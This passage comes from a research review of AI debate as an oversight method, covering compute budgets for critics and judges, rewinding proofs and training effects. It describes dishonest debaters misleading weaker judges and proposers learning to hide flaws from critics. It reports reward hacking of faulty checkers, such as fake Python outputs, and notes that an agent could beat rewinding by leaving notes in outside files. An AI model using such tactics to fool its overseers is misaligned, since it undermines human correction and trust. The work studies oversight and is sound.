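| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 24 | 6.8 points |
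| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 against 16 | 49.5% | −3 | −1.0 points |

Each match covered 291 questions with both assignments, so the margin of error on a win rate is about 4 percentage points. The last two rows are therefore compatible with no effect. Sampling more arguments seems to help weak debaters most, and the benefit seems to level off quickly for strong ones. However, the 32-sample debater also used a different sampling temperature (a setting for randomness), which may have hurt it.

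How much a larger budget helps also depends on the judge. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates as in the first row, the debater with 16 samples won 64.3%, a gap of 102 points instead of the 214 under GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo also selected the most persuasive arguments, so some of the larger gap may come from matching that model's preferences.

### Evidence that honest debaters missed

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran similar debates with people, many of them from New York University's debate team (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). Judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. If a better search had corrected all of these mistakes, accuracy would have risen to about 91%.

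Khan and colleagues found even more room for improvement with AI debaters. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and in 67% of those the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. Correcting the verdict in all of those cases would have raised accuracy to about 96%.

Both figures are upper limits, because a mistake can have several causes. In a third of the mistakes in the study by Michael and colleagues, for example, the judge had ended the debate too early. Finding a missed passage in a short story is also much easier than finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because a debater can reread the story and will usually recognize a useful passage.

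### Separate budgets for the proposer and the critic

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tests more recent models and varies the two debaters' budgets independently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500. The judge, a weaker model (Qwen3.6-35B), estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

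From these samples, the team calculated the outcome for different budgets. A critic with a budget of m draws m critiques and uses the one that lowers the judge's estimate most. A proposer with a budget of n draws n solutions and submits the one with the highest estimate after the critic's attack. The team then measured how often the submitted solution was correct.

The 28 problems were programming tasks, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean. On the programming tasks, a larger proposer budget without a critic raised the judge's estimates but made the submitted solutions less likely to be correct, because the proposer was finding solutions that merely looked right to the judge. Adding one ordinary critique largely fixed this. A rebuttal round helped further on programming and puzzles, but hurt on Lean proofs.

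Raising the critic's budget from one sample to ten made almost no difference on average. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive because the experiment was too small to detect modest gains.

There is also reason to expect mixed results, because the critic had to attack every solution. It was the honest side when the solution was wrong and the dishonest side when it was right. A larger budget gave it better refutations of wrong solutions but also more convincing false objections to correct ones. Similarly, checking a proof repeatedly catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs. If one critique persuades the judge to reject 50% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones, using the most persuasive of ten independent critiques raises these figures to 99.9% and 89%.

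The larger budget did help on five of the ten programming problems, where the strongest critiques included a worked counterexample. One problem asked for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer's program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1). A weak critique used the example of two arms of length one, but an arithmetic mistake led to the conclusion that the formula's answer of 6 was correct. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave 4 as the correct answer for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

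The correct answer is 5. The walk reaches one end in a single step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The stronger critique was therefore right that the program fails on this input, but it miscalculated the correct output. The judge, which had to answer in one word, accepted the objection despite this mistake. A judge that worked through the case would have found both the program's error and the critique's.

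In a follow-up comment on the post, one of the researchers compares two ways of using the critic's samples. Averaging the judge's estimate over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the harshest critique added little beyond that, except on programming tasks with rebuttals. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces their random error by a factor of about three, so extra compute used this way makes the verdict steadier without requiring the critic to find a better refutation.

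The experiment provides little evidence about longer reasoning or tools. To save money, the team turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. A critic that could discard false flaws in private might benefit more from a larger budget.

The team tested giving the proposer more reasoning, with a token allowance matched to the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate did better than this extra reasoning on programming and puzzles, but worse on Lean proofs.

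### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debates in which the judge can see the whole problem. A strong model proposes a solution, and a copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both then argue their positions to a weaker judge, who decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

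The team used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Here are the results for the five pairings of debaters and judge, with the critic's error rates calculated from the team's published counts:

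| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (95% interval) | Wrong solutions the critic rejected | Correct solutions the critic rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) | 73% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) | 49% | 3% |
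| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) | 63% | 16% |

Debate helped in three pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. Elasky and colleagues explain that, for debate to help, the critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does when it sees the solution alone. In the two pairings where debate had no clear effect, the critic was no better than the judge in one and only 0.7 points better in the other.

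The critic's accuracy alone does not predict the result. The Opus and gpt-oss critics rejected similar shares of wrong solutions, but only the Opus judge had much room to improve with its critic's help. Without the critic, that judge often rejected correct solutions, and the critic's first statement made it 33 percentage points more likely to accept them.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the reviewed correct verdicts, depending on the pairing and format, and in at least 91% when a critic was present. In the other two pairings, adding a critic lowered the rate from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These rates come from a single AI reviewer's labels, which the team did not compare with human labels.

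In one gpt-oss debate, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input but misstated the program's output as 0. The judge then wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for zero and declared the program correct with 99% confidence. More search would not have helped this critic, because it had already found a failing input.

In a successful debate, by contrast, a program was supposed to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The critic explained that the total must be at least 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. The judge worked out the minimum itself, then tested the program on a small case that neither debater had tried.

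The explanation is a hypothesis, since there were only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's. This suggests that a more accurate critic would lead to better verdicts, but the team did not test this by varying the critic's budget.

### Rebuttals and the cost of a critique

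Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, leaving out the later speeches cut average token use per problem from 60,300 to 30,600.

Arcadia Alignment did find gains from rebuttals on programming and puzzles. The critics' instructions may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment's critic had to attack even correct solutions, so an honest proposer had many false criticisms to answer, whereas the critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues could agree.

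To test whether debate helps only because it uses more compute, Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary control, on code only, in which two independent consultants each defended their own solution. Using two consultants instead of one raised the score by 2.1 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.6) for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

Their token counts provide broader evidence. A single critique followed by a verdict used fewer tokens than consultancy in all three successful pairings, and the judge made fewer mistakes:

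| Debaters | Tokens per problem, consultancy | Tokens per problem, one critique | Judge errors, consultancy | Judge errors, one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 38,000 | 30,600 | 19.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59,100 | 43,400 | 19.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89,600 | 57,200 | 30.3% | 20.0% |

These counts leave out the tokens used to write the original solution, a number that is the same in both conditions. An independent check therefore seems a better use of tokens than further arguments from the proposer.

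Another way to use extra compute is to run a stronger judge. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as judge raised the score without a critic from 69.2 to 80.5 but barely changed the score with debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's original instructions also inflated the gain. With simpler instructions, it was 7.3 points for the smaller judge and a statistically insignificant 1.9 points for the larger one.

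No debater in the experiment tried to mislead the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a discussion of the work, a commenter objected that the method was more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The results therefore show the value of an honest critic, but not how well that critic would do against a dishonest proposer with an equal budget.

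### How to test extra compute for the honest side alone

None of these experiments reports separate verdicts for debates in which only the honest side had extra compute. Khan and colleagues' tournament included such debates, but its published win rates combine them with debates in which the dishonest side had more compute. Debaters in that tournament used the extra compute only to choose persuasive arguments. Arcadia Alignment gave the critic extra samples whether or not the critic was honest.

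A direct test could work as follows:

1. Collect true and false arguments whose status the experimenters know. The false ones should contain flaws of varying difficulty, measured by how often a single attempt finds them.
2. Give each side 1, 10 or 100 times a basic budget, in all nine combinations. The debaters spend it in private, on longer reasoning or tools as well as on samples.
3. Keep the length of the debate and the number of objections the same throughout. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favor longer arguments, so a debater could otherwise win just by writing more.
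4. Record separately whether the honest side found the flaw, whether it confirmed the flaw and whether the judge agreed.
5. As a control, spend the same extra compute on the judge.

If the honest side finds more flaws but wins no more debates, the judge is the bottleneck, as in the gpt-oss example. If accuracy rises when both budgets grow together, an overseer can improve it by giving both sides more compute, without knowing which is honest. If accuracy rises only when the honest side has the larger budget, the results would show how much larger it must be for flaws of each difficulty.

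The test would need far more than 28 problems. To have the standard 80% chance of detecting an increase in judge accuracy from 75% to 80%, the experimenters would need about 1,100 independent debates for each combination of budgets. Using the same arguments in every combination would reduce that number.

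## Who should get the extra compute when honesty is unknown

Experimenters who assign one debater a wrong answer know which side is honest, so they can give that side ten times the compute. An overseer who uses debate to settle an open question can't do this, because identifying the honest side would require the answer that the debate is supposed to provide. Asking the debaters doesn't help, since a dishonest one will also claim to be honest.

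An overseer can divide compute without knowing which side is honest. It can split the compute equally, give more to the side that earlier evidence supports, give more to the critic, or set a price for extra compute and let the debaters decide whether to pay it.

### Equal budgets

Most experiments treat both sides alike. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and only the judges varied, from non-expert people to small open models.

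Splitting the compute equally requires no information about who is right, but it relies on the truth having an advantage at equal effort. Chen and colleagues list three conditions for debate to work: the two systems have the right incentives, they have the same computational abilities, and one of them is truthful. They doubt that these conditions are realistic.

The rule fails when finding a flaw takes far more compute than hiding it. Suppose a dishonest debater spends 10 units of compute hiding a flaw that takes 1,000 units to find. If each side has 100 units, the false argument gets through. Raising both budgets to 1,000 units would expose it if the dishonest debater has no good use for the extra compute. But if the dishonest debater can use it to hide the flaw better, at the same ratio of 100 to 1, no equal budget is large enough.

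It also isn't obvious what equal compute should mean. A proposer that has to answer 99 subclaims per round has much more to do than a critic that picks one of them, so with the same number of tokens, the critic can think far longer about each decision.

### More for the side that a prior signal favors

The overseer may have some evidence about which side is honest before the debate starts, such as the output of a classifier, the verdict of a shorter debate or the track record of each system. Suppose that the judge is right 75% of the time at equal budgets, 85% when the honest side has more compute and 55% when the dishonest side has more. These figures are illustrative, as are the others in the calculations for this rule and the next two unless a study is named. The 30-point gap between 85% and 55% is plausible, since the tournament run by Khan and colleagues implies gaps of 24 and 55 points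 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with 4 and 16 samples against one.

If the signal points to the honest side with probability q, and that side gets the extra compute, the judge's accuracy is

0.85q + 0.55(1 − q) = 0.55 + 0.30q.

Accuracy is higher than the 75% from an equal split only if q, the probability that the signal is right, is above two thirds. Giving the extra compute to a random side (q = 0.5) yields 70%. More generally, if the right choice raises accuracy by G points (here 10) and the wrong choice lowers it by L points (here 20), the signal must be right with probability above L/(G + L).

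A signal this good could also settle the question without a debate:

| How often the signal is right | Accuracy, equal budgets | Accuracy, more for the favored side | Accuracy, trusting the signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| 66.7% | 75% | 75% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 75% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 78.6% | 75% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| 90% | 75% | 82% | 90% |

Favoring one side is the best of the three policies only when the signal is right between about 67% and 79% of the time. Even then, it beats the better of the other two by at most 2.5 points. With a more reliable signal, the overseer should believe the signal even when the side it opposes wins the debate. If the signal is right 80% of the time, for example, that side wins when it is wrong in 12% of all debates and when it is right in 11%.

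The calculation assumes that the accuracies of 85% and 55% apply regardless of why the signal was wrong. But a false argument that fools a classifier may well fool the judge too. The dishonest side would then get the extra compute in the debates where the honest side most needs help. Dishonest debaters could also learn which features the classifier rewards.

### More for the critic

The overseer always knows which debater is the critic. The critic is the honest side whenever the proposer's claim is false, so giving the critic more compute makes sense if undetected errors are the main problem.

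Let h be the share of claims that are true. If a larger budget for the critic leads the judge to reject more false claims and also more true ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − h) × (extra errors caught) − h × (extra true claims rejected),

with the first bracketed change measured as a share of the false claims and the second as a share of the true ones. Suppose that 90% of claims are true and that the judge catches 30 percentage points more of the errors. This adds 3 points to overall accuracy. If the judge also rejects 2 points more of the true claims, that costs 1.8 points and the larger budget is still worthwhile. At 4 points more, the cost is 3.6 points and accuracy falls.

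| Share of claims that are true | Largest acceptable rise in false rejections, for 30 points more errors caught |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points |
| 75% | 10 points |
| 90% | 3.3 points |
| 99% | 0.3 points |

The more often the proposer is right, the more a critic's false alarms reduce the overseer's accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, having GPT-5-mini check smaller pieces of each proof raised the share of flawed proofs it caught by 16 percentage points but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted by 7 points. By the formula, this improves accuracy only if fewer than about 70% of the proofs are correct, though accounting for the mislabeled proofs raises that threshold somewhat.

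Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a false claim does ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the first term in the formula counts ten times as much. With 90% of claims true, the acceptable rise in false rejections is then about 33 points instead of 3.3. An overseer checking the safety of a dangerous system might therefore favor the critic even if nearly all claims are true.

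In theory, a stronger critic need not cause false rejections. The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues assumes that the judge accepts every correct answer, so the critic has no winning leaf to find. An honest proposer therefore wins against a critic of any size, and the second term of the formula is zero.

A fallible judge changes this. Suppose the judge holds misconceptions about 1% of the 970,299 leaves in the example of the social science papers. A critic can then beat an honest proposer at about 9,700 leaves. A critic that picks leaves at random reaches one of these in 1% of runs. But a critic that can predict the judge's answers has a 95% chance of finding one within about 300 private attempts, and it can then steer the debate there every time.

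A critic can also win with longer arguments rather than better ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that critics trained without a word limit won on almost every prompt. To prevent this, they capped what the judge reads at 150 words but let the critic reason at length in private. An overseer could likewise give the critic more compute for private reasoning while capping the critique's length, although a short critique may leave out details the judge needs.

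### More on request, at a price

Debaters often know better than the overseer whether more compute would help them. Barnes and Christiano devised a rule that uses this knowledge, though they meant it for a different problem. Each round of their structured debates ended with a choice of which disputed claim to examine next. If a random draw decided which debater chose, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it won, and the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to assess.

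Under their solution, called recursion payments, the debater who makes this choice gives up a small part of its score. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay:

- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If one is willing, it chooses where the debate goes next.
- If both are willing, a random draw decides between them.

Suppose that a debater earns 1 point for winning and loses 0.05 points for each choice it makes. A debater who asks the same question 20 times loses 1 point, which cancels the reward for winning. An honest debater with a sound argument might need five choices to reach a claim that the judge can decide, and would lose 0.25 points.

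Payments have no effect on debaters who care only about winning. Barnes and Christiano proposed training debaters to maximize their expected score, though their reason was to discourage exaggerated confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever answer is closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a proper scoring rule, a debater maximizes its expected score by stating the true probability. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, more than the honest one if the claim is true, and ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, less if it is false. On average, it scores about 0.09 less.

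An overseer could sell other forms of extra compute, such as samples, reasoning tokens or tool calls, in the same way as extra rounds. A debater should buy them if the increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by the stakes, is greater than the price.

Such a sale favors the truth only if the honest side benefits more from the purchase. In the example with accuracies of 75%, 85% and 55%, extra compute raises the honest side's chance of winning from 75% to 85%, but the dishonest side's from 25% to 45%. If the price is equivalent to 15 percentage points, the increase exceeds the price only for the dishonest side. The honest side may still offer to pay to keep the compute from its opponent. If a random draw then decides who gets it, accuracy is 70%, compared with 75% at equal budgets.

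Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that their rules don't solve obfuscated arguments, where the honest side can't tell which branch is worth paying to check. If one leaf in a million is false and a purchase covers checking 1,000 leaves, it raises the chance of finding the flaw by only 0.1 percentage points, so the honest side should not pay more than a thousandth of the stakes for it.

### Doing without a truthful debater

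All these rules assume that one of the two debaters is truthful. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) call this a strong assumption, because it means the overseer already has one powerful model on its side. They point out that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is trustworthy.

With a single proposer and no critic, compute doesn't have to be divided between opponents. The proposer has to convince a checker that has far less compute and can ask a human judge a few questions. Chen and colleagues developed protocols of this kind for ε-robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever up to a fraction ε of the human answers it uses are changed. So if the proposer's result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers behind it must be wrong.

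Their protocol for a proposer with limited computing power works as follows:

1. The proposer carries out the whole computation and records every question to the human judge, along with the answer it claims.
2. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so that it can't change the record later.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
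4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, has the proposer reveal them and compares them with the judge's real answers.

For ε = 0.05, the checker compares 40 entries. If just over 5% of entries are wrong, the chance that it misses all of them is about 0.95^40, or 13%. With 90 entries, this falls to about 1%. The number of entries to check doesn't depend on the length of the record.

Robustness is closely related to the stability that debate protocols need, but Li and colleagues allow the checks to focus on the most informative subclaims. In the example with 66 supporting papers out of 99, checking a random paper from all 99 has at least a 17% chance of finding a wrong answer, compared with 26% for checking one from the 66.

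Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't work well for one of their examples, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose the contract has 500 passages and five people review each one. The proposer can hide one bad passage by falsifying only three of the 2,500 reviews. The computation therefore tolerates only two wrong answers, which makes ε 0.0008, and the checker would need to make 2,500 comparisons. Having one person read every passage would take less work.

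### Rewinding the proposer

Guan and colleagues make the single-proposer approach more efficient by letting the overseer save an AI model's state and restore it later. They call the result a rewindable interactive proof.

If a checker asked for entries from a long record one at a time, a dishonest proposer could adapt its later answers to the earlier questions. Chen and colleagues prevent this with the cryptographic fingerprint. Guan and colleagues instead have the checker restore the proposer to the same saved state before each question. The proposer can't remember the other questions, so its answers are the same as if it had fixed the whole record in advance.

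| | Chen and colleagues, cryptographic protocol | Guan and colleagues, rewinding |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the judge | Proportional to 1/ε | Proportional to 1/ε |
| Checker's running time | Grows with the input length and 1/ε | Grows with the input and output lengths and 1/ε, after one reading of the whole computation |
| Proposer's running time | Polynomial in the size of the computation | Roughly proportional to the size of the computation |
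| Holds against | Proposers with limited compute | Proposers with unlimited compute, if the checker can fully rewind them |

With rewinding, shown in the last row, the overseer can give the proposer any amount of compute without helping a dishonest one cheat. In the theoretical version, a false result passes one run with a probability of at most one third, and 13 runs reduce this to less than one in a million. But the guarantee fails if the proposer can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind. For example, an AI agent could leave itself notes about earlier questions by writing to an outside file or messaging another agent.

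The team tested rewinding on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset from Irving and colleagues' debate experiment. As in that experiment, a classifier that is given only six pixels of an image took the place of the human judge. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit.

The number of selections ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the median number of questions the checker had to ask stayed between 74 and 80 because median robustness barely changed (0.30 to 0.32). These questions keep the chance of accepting a false result below about one in a trillion.

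For the largest computation, the checker took 12% as long as a direct calculation, while the proposer took about 60 times as long. The checker became faster than direct calculation only at about 7 million selections. With 256 selections, it took nearly 7,000 times as long as direct calculation. These ratios understate the benefit for realistic uses, since the program looked up the classifier's answers in a table. If each answer took a person several minutes, asking 80 questions instead of 67 million would matter far more than the proposer's overhead.

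Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their 50 images for robustness, so the results don't show how common robust problems are. They also note that for a simple majority vote, the checker could have sampled about 80 selections itself and estimated the result without a proposer. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the computation does more with the answers than count them. The experiment also assumed that saving and restoring the proposer's state used no computational resources, which would not be true of a large language model.

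Both approaches require a full description of the computation before the proof begins. An overseer has such a description for a fixed procedure, but not for an open-ended question such as whether a statistical assumption is justified. In a debate, the proposer can work out how to split the claim as it goes. Chen and colleagues say that tasks the overseer doesn't know how to carry out are an open problem.

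Without a critic, the overseer also has no model that can find a particular flaw. If a million-step argument depends on a single false step, 90 random checks have a 0.009% chance of finding it. An honest critic that knows which step is false only needs to show the judge that step.

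## What unequal budgets teach the debaters in training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, in which both debaters learn from many wins and losses. The critic's budget therefore affects both the verdict on the current answer and the kinds of answers the proposer learns to give.

### When lying stops paying

Suppose a proposer earns 1 point if the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts true answers with probability t and false ones with probability f, true answers score higher on average when t is greater than f. The difference t − f is called Youden's index, or J.

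Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. In the method they studied, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At J = 0, training pushes in neither direction. When the team added random errors to the rewards for programming tasks, accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J, as the equation predicts.

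A critic therefore doesn't have to expose most false answers. If the judge rejects 30% of false answers and 10% of true ones, J is 0.2 and training still favors the truth, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. But false alarms reduce J as much as correct rejections increase it. In an earlier example, using the most persuasive of ten critiques raised the rejection rate from 50% to 99.9% for wrong solutions and from 20% to 89% for correct ones. J fell from 0.3 to 0.11, so the larger budget weakened the training signal even though the judge rejected nearly every wrong solution. The judge also accepted very few solutions overall. If half the solutions are wrong, about 64% of groups of eight contain no accepted solution and so give the proposer no training signal.

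Harsher penalties don't change the condition. If a rejected answer loses L points, the advantage of telling the truth becomes J × (1 + L), which has the same sign as J. The penalty does matter if the proposer can decline to answer and earn zero. A lie that the judge rejects with probability c then earns a positive score on average if c is below 1/(1 + L). For c = 1/64, the penalty has to exceed 63 points to deter the lie. But with a penalty that large, an honest proposer will also stop answering if the judge wrongly rejects more than about 1 in 64 of its answers.

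### When the critic almost never succeeds

J can be positive but too small to learn from. In the tree with 99 subclaims per split and three levels, a critic who picks branches at random has a 1 in 970,299 chance of reaching a single false leaf in each debate. Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained debaters for 32,768 debates (256 steps of 128). In a training run of that length, a random critic would have about a 3% chance of ever reaching the false leaf.

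If every split is robust and ρ is 4, Li and colleagues' sampling protocol catches a lie at least once in 64 debates. The same run would then produce about 512 successes.

The contrast between the robust and fragile trees is sharper when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge makes random errors on 1% of leaves. In the robust tree, an honest proposer then loses 1% of debates and a dishonest one loses about 2.5%, so J is about 0.015. In the fragile tree, J is about one in a million, and even a slight bias in the judge could outweigh it.

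The critic in the sampling protocol also has one best strategy whatever the proposer does, whereas a critic in prover-estimator debate may need more training each time the proposer changes. Li and colleagues argue that their kind of equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in training, but they have not tested this. Guan and Hou tried to train a critic for prover-estimator debate, but its estimates did not reliably improve.

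Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist even if the debaters can't learn it. In their model, the debaters have to learn from the verdicts which arguments convince the judge. In some cases, two cooperating debaters learn to give the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but two opponents never do.

Wrong verdicts can also cause more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but after k wrong verdicts, any learner's mistakes may be proportional to d × k. With ordinary labeled examples, k wrong labels cause only a little more than k mistakes when k is large. These are worst cases, and typical debates may be easier to learn from.

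Training also can't reinforce behavior that never occurs. In Rad and colleagues' equation, if every answer is wrong at the start, p stays at 1. Similarly, training can't reward valid refutations if the critic never produces any. A large search budget early in training could produce the first valid refutations, and the critic might then learn to find similar flaws with less search.

### Selection for flaws that the critic misses

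Suppose a proposer writes many false arguments, and the chance p that a single search finds an argument's flaw is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. An argument survives N independent searches with probability (1 − p)^N. On average, a share 1/(N + 1) of the arguments survives, and the mean of p among the survivors is 1/(N + 2).

| Searches per argument | False arguments that survive | Mean detection chance among survivors |
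|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 8 | 11% | 10% |
| 64 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Eight searches remove 89% of the false arguments, but the flaws in the rest are on average five times as hard to find. If training rewards the arguments that survive, the proposer will write more like them. In a simple model, suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of every kind of argument by its chance of survival. Ten rounds of eight searches then select as strongly as 80 searches would, and the average chance that a single search finds the flaw falls to 1.2%. The critic's eight searches, which caught 89% of the false arguments in the first round, now catch only about 9%.

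The same process also removes most of the false arguments. If half of the arguments were true at the start and the judge accepted all the true ones, only about 1.2% would be false after ten rounds. The danger is greatest on questions where the proposer rarely or never finds a true answer, because the only arguments that earn a reward there may be false ones with well-hidden flaws.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a checker that always makes the same mistake affects training. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers with a checker that was correct except for one deliberate fault. Random errors and consistent rejections of one answer format mostly delayed learning. Consistently accepting certain wrong answers was much more harmful.

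In one case, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model still reasoned mostly correctly, but it learned little more once almost every response earned a reward.

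The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were close to the right one. Accepting only those that were too high, or only those too low, led to fewer errors at the start but worse results than accepting both. A critic's average detection rate before training may likewise be a poor predictor of what a proposer will learn to exploit.

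In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and concluded that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They point out that the model in Egashira and colleagues' experiments didn't exploit a fault that worked only half the time. This suggests that a critic with unpredictable misses is safer than one with a fixed blind spot, which more samples would not remove.

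Gupta and Joshi also cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That comparison used fixed sets of answers, and they note that nobody has directly measured how often models in training come to exploit such errors. A critic's budget may still have to grow during training to keep its detection rate constant.

Occasional strong checks can help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. A perfect check every ten steps prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse with "python" took one every second step. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A developer could similarly give the critic a very large budget in a small share of debates, although this wouldn't make it a perfect checker.

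### More compute in training or in use

The critic's budget in training doesn't have to match its budget when people use the system. With the same uniform spread of detection chances and a single round of selection, the two budgets combine as follows:

| Searches in training | Searches in use | Flawed arguments that survive training | Survivors caught in use | Flawed arguments that survive both |
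|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 11.1% | 47% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 64 | 11.1% | 88% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 8 | 1.5% | 11% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 64 | 1.5% | 50% | 0.8% |

In this simple model, the order doesn't change the final share, because 72 searches remove the same flaws in either order, but it does change the total compute. If training takes a million debates and the system later gives a billion answers, adding one search to every training debate takes a thousandth as much compute as adding one search to every answer.

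The order also affects how to interpret the critic's results. After training with 64 searches, a critic with eight searches catches only 11% of the remaining flaws. If that critic rarely objects, the proposer may be making few errors, or its errors may be too well hidden for the critic to find.

A critic is a better test if it has a larger budget in use than it had in training, because the proposer hasn't learned to get past it. This advantage fades once the critic's verdicts feed back into training. It is also smaller if the proposer has spent many rounds adapting to blind spots that the critic still has with the larger budget.

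### A critic trained alongside the proposer

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained debaters on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The proposer and critic were copies of one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The debaters' model started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

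Each debate went as follows:

1. The proposer reasoned in private and wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r. With six of the eight votes, for example, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

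The team compared this with training in which the judge read the solution without a critique, and with training that rewarded answers for matching the known correct ones. The first two setups used the correct answers only to measure results.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

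The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The team calculated a 99.87% chance that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledged that this figure was too high because the calculation treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

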